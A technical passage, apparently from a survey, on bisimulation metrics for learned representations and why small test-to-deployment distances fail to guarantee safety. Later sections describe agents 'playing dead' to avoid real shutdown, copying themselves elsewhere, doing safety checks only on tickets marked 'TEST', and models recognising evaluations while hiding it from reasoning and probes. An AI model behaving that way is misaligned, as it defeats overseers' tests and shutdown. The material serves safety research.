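$$J = \Big( \|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big) \Big)^2.$$

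The first term is the distance between the codes, summed over coordinates. The other two together are the on-policy formula's estimate of what that distance should be. $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next code as a normal distribution. $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and then takes the square root. For normal distributions with independent coordinates, it equals $\sqrt{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \|\sigma_i - \sigma_j\|^2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations.

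Training repeatedly updates the policy, the encoder and the model that predicts the next code. The $W_2$ term stays fixed as a target during the encoder update.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots that act from camera images. With plain backgrounds, the best results generally came from a method that reconstructs images. When natural videos played behind the robot, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. Policies trained with drifting coloured circles in the background also generalised to natural videos not seen in training.

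They also trained policies to drive on a simulated highway among 20 other vehicles. Over 100 test episodes, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no special loss for the encoder. But DBC's average crash intensity was 2,673, worse than DeepMDP's 1,958. The reward may explain this, because a metre of progress adds 1 while a newton-second of collision impulse subtracts only 0.0001. An impulse of 2,673 therefore cancels the reward for 27 centimetres of progress. The encoder learns distances based on this reward, which the force of a crash barely affects except through the progress the car loses afterwards.

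### Independent sampling in place of the best coupling

DBC gets around the transport problem by assuming normal distributions. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, avoid it without that assumption. MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings". Instead of searching for the coupling that keeps two copies of the system closest together, it lets them move independently:

$$U(x,y) = |r(x) - r(y)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(x', y')\big], \qquad x' \text{ and } y' \text{ independent}$$

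The independent coupling is a valid coupling, so $U$ is never smaller than the on-policy bisimulation distance and still bounds the difference in value.

Computing $U$ takes roughly $|S|^4$ operations, compared with $|S|^5|A|$ for the exact metric over all actions. The factor $|A|$ disappears because the policy is fixed, which would help the exact metric too. The greater benefit is that one recorded step from $x$ and one from $y$ are enough to update the estimate of $U(x,y)$, in the same way that standard algorithms learn values from data. Castro and colleagues prove that in a finite environment these updates converge to the exact $U$ if every pair keeps receiving them, the step sizes shrink suitably and rewards depend only on the state. By contrast, sampling the best coupling gives biased estimates.

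The price is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Two identical working machines that fail independently will usually fail at different times. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this gives:

| Pair of working machines | MICo distance | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and tested | 15.0 | 0 |
| Tested and deployed | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Deployed and deployed | 28.7 | 0 |

Under MICo, a deployed machine is closer to a tested machine than to an exact copy of itself. Training an encoder to ignore the background requires a distance of zero between two pictures of the same situation, but MICo doesn't generally give zero in a random environment.

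Adding a MICo loss improved a range of existing agents on many Atari games, and it improved SAC and DBC on simulated robots.

### Codes that merge and codes that fly apart

DBC can fail in two opposite ways, as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) show in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*.

The first is *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every state nearly the same code. Assume that the transitions aren't random, and draw two states independently from the policy's long-run distribution. One step later, the pair still has the same distribution. The average distance $D$ therefore satisfies $D = R + \gamma D$, where $R$ is the average difference in reward, and so

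$$D = \frac{R}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the policy hasn't received a reward, as is common early in training, $R$ and every distance are zero. The encoder then learns to give every state the same code, and a policy acting on identical codes has no way to find the reward.

This failure matters here because safety costs are sparse, almost by design. The test machine has a 90% chance of running for 100 steps without a breakdown, and every cost in such a record is zero. An encoder trained only on this cost can give every image the same code, including images of a cracked part about to break, and still have a loss of exactly zero.

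The second failure is *explosion*, in which the codes spread out without limit. True distances can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, but DBC relies on a learned model of the next code, and that model's predictions are unbounded. Suppose it predicts next codes that are 2% farther apart than the current ones. A discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ doesn't offset this, since $0.99 \times 1.02$ is more than 1. The encoder stretches its codes to match, the model learns the stretched codes, and the distances keep growing.

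Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong stop the growth by forcing all codes and predictions into a ball whose diameter is the largest possible true distance. They add two training signals to counter collapse. One is a bonus reward for reaching states where the model predicts badly, which encourages exploration. The other requires the encoder to keep enough information to work out which action led from one code to the next.

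They tested these changes on control tasks with sparse rewards and meaningless random numbers in the input. In one task, a cart balanced a pole but earned a reward only when the pole's angle was within 1% of the usual range. DBC's codes grew extremely large and it failed, while limiting the codes to the ball greatly improved its performance. In another, a car had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and every method without the bonus stayed near zero reward. DBC with only the bonus was unstable, but DBC with both the ball and the bonus succeeded.

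The bonus helps the policy but changes what the distance measures. While the bonus is active, two states can be far apart because the model predicts one of them poorly, even if their true rewards are identical. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It prevents collapse by using predicted rewards in place of observed ones, and its proof assumes that the predictions contain some random error. If all the true rewards are zero, that error keeps the codes apart, so their spread gives no information about risk.

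### The errors that a bound would need

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also prove a bound for learned distances. Merge all states whose codes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a metric with the same discount factor as the value, the policy's value in the merged model differs from its true value by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(2\varepsilon + E_\phi + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}E_r + \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}E_P\right).$$

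$E_\phi$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of states, between the distance of their codes and the distance the learned model implies. $E_r$ is the largest reward error, and $E_P$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted next states, with the true metric as its ground distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an $E_\phi$ of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound, out of a possible 100, while an $E_r$ of 0.01 adds 200.

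All three are worst cases over the whole environment, while training measures only the average loss on recorded steps. Measuring $E_P$ directly would also require the true metric, which the encoder was supposed to replace.

A shorter horizon for the metric reduces the effect of model errors, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong got surprisingly strong results that way. A guarantee then needs a term for the rewards that the metric ignores. With a discount factor of 0.9 in the metric and 0.99 in the value, that term alone is 180, so a setting that works well in training can make the guarantee vacuous.

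### A target that moves with the policy

The policy changes throughout training, and the on-policy distance changes with it. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Trusted Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, limit how fast this can happen. If two policies differ by a total variation distance of at most $\tau$ in every state, no distance changes by more than

$$\frac{2\tau}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

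At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is $20{,}000\,\tau$, so the limit is vacuous even for policies that choose different actions only one time in 200. An encoder that fitted an earlier policy may fit poorly after the policy changes.

Kemertas and Jepson also study a training loop that estimates the metric for the current policy, merges nearby states, computes values in the merged model, improves the policy and repeats. They bound the final policy's loss relative to the best possible policy, but the bound grows with the cube of the effective horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if states within a radius of 0.001 are merged, the bound allows a loss of 3,960 out of a possible 100, even if every other step is exact. Smaller policy updates reduce the part of the bound that comes from an unfinished estimate of the metric, but not the part that comes from merging.

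They also fill a gap in the earlier theory by proving that a bisimulation metric exists when $W_2$ replaces the ordinary Wasserstein distance, as in DBC, and that this metric is never smaller than the ordinary one. The exact $W_2$ metric therefore still bounds differences in value. DBC's loss differs slightly from this metric because the loss measures codes in one norm and predictions in another.

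The practical algorithm limits how far the policy can move between updates. On the pole-balancing task, the strictest limit gave the most stable training. On a pendulum task, the limit didn't help and could slow learning.

### How much of the benefit comes from the metric

DBC and its successors combine the metric loss with other changes, so a better score doesn't show which part helped. To separate these effects, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric loss. The five were DBC, a version of DBC with limited codes, MICo, and two later methods that build on MICo, SimSR and RAP. The study covered 34 simulated control tasks, 20 with numerical readings and 14 with camera images. Adding different kinds of noise produced 370 configurations, each trained 12 times for numerical tasks or 5 times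 for image tasks.

Besides reward, they measured how well each encoder ignores noise. Let $P$ be the average distance between the codes of two observations that show the same underlying state with different noise, and $N$ the average distance for two observations drawn at random. The *denoising factor* is

$$\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

It is 1 if the encoder removes the noise completely and 0 if noise separates the codes as much as real differences do.

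SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks. DBC, the usual point of comparison in this field, was consistently the worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP performed well. The standard test, a greyscale video behind the robot, was little harder than a plain background, so much of the earlier evidence for these methods came from an easy test. The hardest setting for images was random noise in every background pixel.

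The most revealing comparison involves *layer normalisation*, a routine step that rescales a network's outputs to a standard size. Luo and colleagues ran all seven methods with and without it on six noisy numerical tasks. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these scores, out of 1,000:

| Method | Metric loss | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
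| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with limited codes | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With this one change, DeepMDP matches the best metric method. SimSR gains nothing from the change, probably because it already has its own form of normalisation. Like DeepMDP, SimSR also has a loss for predicting the next code from the present one. When Luo and colleagues removed that loss from SimSR, its performance fell sharply.

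They then trained separate encoders with the metric loss alone, while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. These encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder that learned only to predict its own next code. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve denoising further. MICo's denoising factor stayed relatively low, as expected from its nonzero self-distances.

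Part of the explanation is theoretical. Irrelevant noise doesn't affect the exact all-actions metric, but every method in the study approximates the on-policy metric or MICo. Noise can affect the on-policy metric if the policy reacts to it, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or $1/\gamma$ one step later, which have the same discounted value, and it chooses based on the colour of the wall. The colour doesn't affect the value, but scenes with different wall colours lead to different reward sequences, so the on-policy distance between them is 2.

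The study covers simulated control, mostly of moving bodies, with one basic learning algorithm. In that setting, it is strong evidence that normalisation and prediction account for most of the robustness that earlier papers credited to metrics, though metrics may contribute more elsewhere. The denoising factor also has limited value for safety because both of its averages depend on how often the policy visits each state. An encoder could therefore merge a rare dangerous state with a safe one and still score close to 1.

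### One encoder for simulation and reality

The methods so far compare states within one environment. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, train a single encoder for a simulator and a real robot, with losses that imitate the generalised metric of Tao and colleagues. The engineer doesn't need to know the true state in either environment, since the encoder works from the history of images and actions. It works as follows:

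1. Record about 200 runs in the target environment, and cut them into short segments.
2. For each segment, put the simulator into the same visible starting position and replay the same actions, which gives matched pairs of histories.
3. Train the encoder so that both histories in a pair predict the real reward, each code predicts the next one, and the two predicted distributions of the next code have a small Wasserstein distance.
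4. Freeze the encoder, train a policy on its codes in the simulator, and run that policy in the target environment without further training.

Deng and Hanna tested BIFROST in two mazes, where a second simulator stood in for reality, and on a low-cost robot arm. In one task the arm had to push a T-shaped block into place, and in another it had to move to a position shown in a picture.

| Method | Maze, view from above | Maze, robot's own camera | Real arm, block in place | Real arm, joint error |
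|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.4° |
| Same data, no alignment | 63% | 17% | 28% | 11.8° |
| Separate corrections for images and physics | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.2° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.6° |

The second row is the fairest test of the alignment because that method uses the same data. The gain over that method is large in three of the four tasks. The lead over separate corrections is less certain on the real arm, where each figure comes from three training runs and the results for the block varied by 7 to 9 percentage points.

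Simulator scores can predict transfer poorly. In another experiment, using the maze with the robot's own camera, aligning only the average predicted code raised the return in the training simulator from 0.47 to 0.51 but roughly halved the return in the target environment, from 0.25 to 0.13. Deng and Hanna suggest that the encoder still separated the two environments by the spread of its predictions, which this version of the loss ignored.

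An engineer can't use BIFROST's alignment loss as a distance between environments, because the loss falls as the encoder trains, while the true distance between a simulator and a real robot stays the same. The loss would even be zero for an encoder that gave every image the same code. The reward loss discourages the encoder from ignoring differences between images, but only differences that affect the task reward. A small final alignment loss therefore shows that the encoder gives the two environments similar codes, which is correct only if the environments behave alike.

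Deng and Hanna describe how training on paired real and simulated histories can go wrong in robot grasping, where an error of a millimetre can decide whether the grip holds. If the real gripper holds and the simulated one slips, the two histories stay paired, and training keeps pushing their codes together. The encoder then learns to hide a difference that an engineer most needs to know about. They add that the policy may reach states in the simulator that the paired data never covered, where the codes are unreliable and the policy can exploit their errors.

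### Checking a learned distance

A learned distance could still serve as the guess in the kind of check that gave the bound of 14 for the two machines. Let $g$ be the learned distance between simulated and real states. Put it into the right-hand side of the on-policy formula, and let $e$ be the largest amount by which the result exceeds $g$ for any pair. Then

$$g + \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

is a valid upper bound on the true distance. Adding a constant $k$ to every distance raises the right-hand side by only $\gamma k$, so a constant of $e/(1-\gamma)$ is enough to absorb the excess. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an excess of 0.01 adds 1 to the bound.

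A computer can carry out this check for a small finite model, but nobody can do it for camera images, because $e$ is a maximum over every pair of images and depends on the real transition probabilities. One bad pair is enough to invalidate the bound, so estimating an average excess from recorded steps, though easy, would not verify it.

An engineer who wants to certify a policy that acts on images has to test the encoder and policy together under deployment conditions. Good scores with unfamiliar backgrounds are a reason to expect this test to go well, but they don't put an upper bound on the chance of failure.

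## Small distances that hide unsafe behaviour

A system may be dangerous in deployment even if an engineer computes the exact distance between the test and deployment environments and finds it tiny. Gunter and colleagues worked out how this can happen for one kind of safety: whether an AI agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will still accept it in a similar one. They chose shutdown because an agent has to keep running to seek power, under nearly any definition of power-seeking. The safe states are usually ones in which the agent is off for good, but the designer can be stricter and count only runs in which the agent shut down within five minutes, or without launching other agents elsewhere.

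### When near-optimal agents keep shutting down

Their first result covers every policy that is close to optimal, so nobody needs to know which one training will produce. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if, from every state, its expected reward is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable. Suppose that every $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in the test environment reaches a safe state within an expected $N$ steps, wherever it starts. Then there is some $\delta > 0$ for which every $\varepsilon/2$-optimal policy in deployment does so within $N+1$ steps, on two conditions:

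1. The Hausdorff distance between the environments, based on the bisimulation metric, is below $\delta$.
2. In deployment, every safe state is more than $\sqrt\delta$ away from every state that isn't safe.

The proof depends on the second condition, *isolation*. If two groups of states are at least $\sqrt\delta$ apart, a transport plan with total cost $\delta$ can move at most $\sqrt\delta$ of probability from one to the other. Both environments then have nearly the same probability of entering a safe state at each step, so the expected time to shutdown is nearly the same. The extra step and the halved $\varepsilon$ are arbitrary, and any smaller allowance also works if $\delta$ is small enough.

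The theorem gives no formula for $\delta$, but the $\delta$ it requires can be extremely small. Suppose the agent shuts down with probability 0.001 per step, so that $N = 1{,}000$. To stay within 1,001 steps, the deployed probability must be at least 0.000999, which allows a drop of only about $10^{-6}$. The proof guarantees agreement only to within $\sqrt\delta$, so $\delta$ would have to be about $10^{-12}$, on a scale where the largest distance is 1.

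### Playing dead

The theorem is false without isolation. Gunter and colleagues prove this by redirecting every transition that led to shutdown to a state that closely resembles shutdown but can be exited. They call this "playing dead", after similar behaviour in experiments with digital organisms.

For a numerical example, let $\gamma = 0.99$. In the test environment, the agent runs a task, earns a reward of 1 and is then off permanently. In deployment, it goes into standby instead. Neither state earns any reward, but in standby the agent can try to wake up, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.00001. Once awake, it runs the task again and returns to standby.

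Let $x$ be the distance between standby and off. If the agent wakes, it earns 1 and goes back to standby, so a waking agent is at distance $1 + 0.99x$ from one that is off. Therefore

$$x = 0.99\,\big[0.99999\,x + 0.00001\,(1 + 0.99x)\big], \qquad \text{so } x \approx 0.00099,$$

out of a possible 100. The starting states are slightly closer still. Yet the expected time to shutdown has gone from one step to infinity. An agent that takes ten steps a second would wake about every three hours.

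The distance is small partly because the agent wakes after 100,000 steps on average, far beyond the effective horizon of 100. But raising the discount factor wouldn't help by itself, because the agent spends only about one step in 100,000 on the task, so the distance stays near 0.001% of its maximum for any $\gamma$ close to 1. The other cause is that the reward is based on completed tasks and doesn't include the loss of control. If the designer instead sets a penalty of 1 for every step after the agent first wakes, the distance is 0.1% of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 91% at $\gamma = 0.999999$.

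On the theorem's scale, standby is about 0.00001 away from off, while isolation requires a distance of more than 0.003. An engineer who checked would see the problem, but the condition is about the deployment environment, so the engineer has to know every state there that resembles shutdown. Someone who doesn't know that the system can leave standby will model it as another off state, and isolation will appear to hold.

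The metric also compares only rewards and transitions. If the agent copies itself to another server, stays there permanently and earns no further reward, that state is at distance 0 from the state of being switched off. Someone has to check separately that the states marked safe are safe.

### A fixed policy on a space of embeddings

The first theorem assumes a known reward and a nearly optimal agent, and few language models meet those conditions. Gunter and colleagues therefore prove a second result for one fixed policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and the actions are the tokens (pieces of text) it can produce. The state is the model's *embedding* of its input, a list of numbers in one of its inner layers, plus any facts about the world that the model can't see.

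Deployment can differ from testing in two ways. The inputs may be slightly different, which moves the embeddings, and a given token may lead to different next states. The distance adds up both:

$$D = \tfrac12\,|S|\, b \sum_s |\text{movement of } s| \;+\; \sum |\text{change in each transition probability}|$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $b$ limits how fast the token probabilities change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of eventually reaching a safe state falls by at most

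$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right) |S_{\text{safe}}| \; D,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states. The number $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix among states from which the agent can still reach shutdown but hasn't yet. Roughly, it is the probability that the outcome remains open for another step.

Suppose an agent shuts down with probability 0.1 per step and otherwise continues, so $\lambda = 0.9$ and the multiplier is 110. In deployment, the agent also has a 0.001 probability per step of entering a state from which it never shuts down. Then $D = 0.002$ and the bound is 0.22, while the true drop is 0.0099. If the shutdown probability is instead 0.001 per step, the multiplier is about a million.

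The smoothness condition requires the policy to be differentiable, with a bounded derivative, around every embedding. A model that samples each token according to its probability satisfies this, but one that always picks the most likely token doesn't, because a tiny movement in the embedding can change which token is most likely. Even for a smooth model, $b$ may be very large.

The factor $|S|$ makes the formula useless for a real language model. With a million states that each move by 0.001 and $b = 1$, $D$ is 500 million. But we can avoid the factor $|S|$. If no embedding moves by more than $r$ and the transitions are unchanged, the total variation distance between the next-state distributions is at most $br/2$. By the overlap argument from the simulation lemma, the probability of any outcome within $H$ tokens then changes by at most $1-(1-br/2)^H$, however many states there are. If $br/2$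 is 0.001, this limit is 9.5% for a reply of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge limits to both theorems. The changes they permit may be smaller than any practical control scheme can achieve. Eventual shutdown doesn't rule out earlier harm, and any environment can pass the test trivially, because a shutdown chance of $1/N$ at every step brings the expected time to shutdown down to $N$, and for large $N$ this is a very small change. They also expect the second result to become harder to use as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling test inputs from real ones, so the embeddings of the two will lie further apart, though an engineer can measure that separation directly.

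### A cue that the designer left out

A policy that can tell the test environment from deployment undermines all the fixed-policy bounds, as well as the embedding result. These bounds assume that the policy acts the same way in matched states. This is true by definition if the state includes everything the policy reacts to, but the designers who choose the state may leave something out.

Suppose an AI agent maintains the two-state machine. At each step it can do a full check, which keeps the failure rate at 0.001, or skip it, which raises the rate to 0.003. The machine responds identically in testing and deployment, so the distance between the environments is 0. But job tickets in the test begin with "TEST", and the agent does the full check only when it sees that prefix. Its discounted cost is 9.01 in testing and 22.90 in deployment.

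The on-policy distance doesn't help if the engineer computes it from test records, which describe an agent that always does the check. If the engineer adds the ticket to the state, the on-policy distance becomes the correct 13.89, but computing it requires knowing what the agent does with real tickets. The all-actions distance is still 0, because the ticket affects neither the costs nor the machine.

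This problem affects the first shutdown theorem less because the theorem covers only near-optimal policies. An agent that scores badly on the stated reward whenever it sees a real ticket isn't near-optimal in deployment, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the engineer would have to show that the agent is near-optimal in deployment, and good test results don't establish that.

Hiding the ticket number from the agent would solve this problem, but evaluators can only hide cues that somebody has noticed, and some are subtle. For example, evaluators often write a model's earlier turns for it to see how it behaves halfway through a task. Frontier models can distinguish these turns from their own output more often than chance, according to *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

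### How often language models recognise tests

Researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use most directly by asking them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). They report the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. Developers have since released stronger models, which probably do at least as well.

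These scores give a lower bound on total variation distance, the measure used for environments. If a model achieves an AUROC of $A$, the distance between the two sets of transcripts is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}$, which is 0.31 for the lowest score and 0.53 for the highest. A bound on failure probability that uses the distance between whole conversations would therefore allow a gap of at least 31 to 53 percentage points between testing and deployment, which is too loose for almost any guarantee. Some of the distance comes from the tasks, since exam questions are rarer in real use, and a model may never act on that difference.

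The scores also depend on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions could change the AUROC by up to 0.08, and that differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. They assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but this can show the opposite trend from asking the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. If the maintenance agent recognised 12.5% of tests and then 45.5%, and did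 full checks only in those runs, its tested cost would fall from 21.2 to 16.6, while its deployed cost would stay at 22.9.

How many mentions the evaluator counts also depends on which text they read. For Claude Opus 4.8, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear signs of test recognition in 5.1% of the raw reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

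A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses did. Such a signal shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

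Donnelly and colleagues checked these internal methods by training a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool built without information about the sign. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear, even though this case was easier than most because the model relied on conspicuous cues. A negative result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

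### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters for a safety guarantee only if it changes what the model does, and there is fairly strong evidence that it can. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered the internal activity associated with test awareness, which in some cases changed whether a model complied with a harmful request. One model complied when its awareness was increased, and another when it was reduced. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour.

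These experiments change a model's internals, which may have other effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), as summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, instead inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models, and found at most small effects on the answers. But a model may still recognise a test after the remarks are removed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to write code differently in tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing, one model still had a gap of 7.0% between test and deployment, and another had a gap of 65.3%. Because these models were trained to behave differently, the figures don't show how common such gaps are in other models.

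Nobody has a good estimate of how much recognizing a test changes a current frontier model's failure rate in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues recount that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

### The gap for language-model agents

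Test recognition is only one reason why an agent may behave differently after release. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, describe the whole gap in the language of MDPs. For a policy $\pi$, it is

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{test}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{deployment}}(\pi),$$

where $\psi$ is the same performance score in each environment. They sort the causes by the part of the MDP that differs. Observations differ when real users make typing errors or write in other languages. Actions differ when the agent has to choose among many overlapping tools, some with misleading names. Transitions differ when a tool times out or returns half an answer. Rewards differ when deployment has fees and delays that the test didn't count.

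In their main example, an agent has to call a tool whose settings must be in English, but the user writes in Chinese. The agent often picks the right tool but fills in a setting in Chinese, which makes the call invalid. Switching the request from English to Chinese raised the error rate from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

The tool responds to a given call in the same way whatever language the user speaks. If the designer leaves language out of the state, the distance between the two environments is therefore 0, as it was with the job tickets. Yet the same change of language added 15 percentage points of error for one model and 41 for another, and neither had to recognise a test for this to happen. A distance that ignores the policy is the same for both models, so it could not have predicted both increases.

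Liu and colleagues propose a research agenda and stress tests, and they don't derive a bound. Their scheme is still useful to someone who wants one, because it separates the differences that an engineer can count from those that nobody can yet measure:

| Part of the gap | What engineers can measure now | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Change in errors under chosen typos, languages and formats | An upper limit on the distance between all test inputs and all real ones |
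| Actions | Errors when similar or misleading tools are present | Effects of tools that don't exist yet |
| Transitions | Rates of timeouts and partial answers, from logs | Responses to actions that nobody has tried |
| Rewards | Delays and fees | Harms that the score leaves out |
| Test recognition | How well a model separates tests from real use when asked | Whether it silently recognised a particular test, and from which cue |

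The upper limit in the first row cannot be obtained in practice because two samples of conversations share almost no text, so a direct estimate of total variation would be close to 1 whatever the true distance. A classifier gives only a lower limit on the distance, since a better classifier might separate the samples more clearly.

A developer can also try to remove this difference instead of measuring it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers replay earlier real conversations and let the new model write the next reply. In these replays, the new model mentioned tests about as often as in production, and much less often than in traditional tests. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* that the team committed to its predictions of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates before looking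 at the model's usage data. According to the team's own summary, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, compared with 54% for a baseline that used difficult prompts.

This is good evidence that realistic inputs make tests more informative. It doesn't put an upper bound on the gap, because the old conversations can't include situations that only the new model creates, and testers have to simulate an agent's tools. Rare failures may also be missing from the sample.

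An engineer who never noticed the letters on the maintenance agent's test tickets would have to find the problem in the deployment records. Over 3,000 working steps, the agent would cause about nine failures, but the test predicted three. An alarm set to go off at seven failures would do so 79% of the time for this agent and 3% of the time for an agent that did every check.
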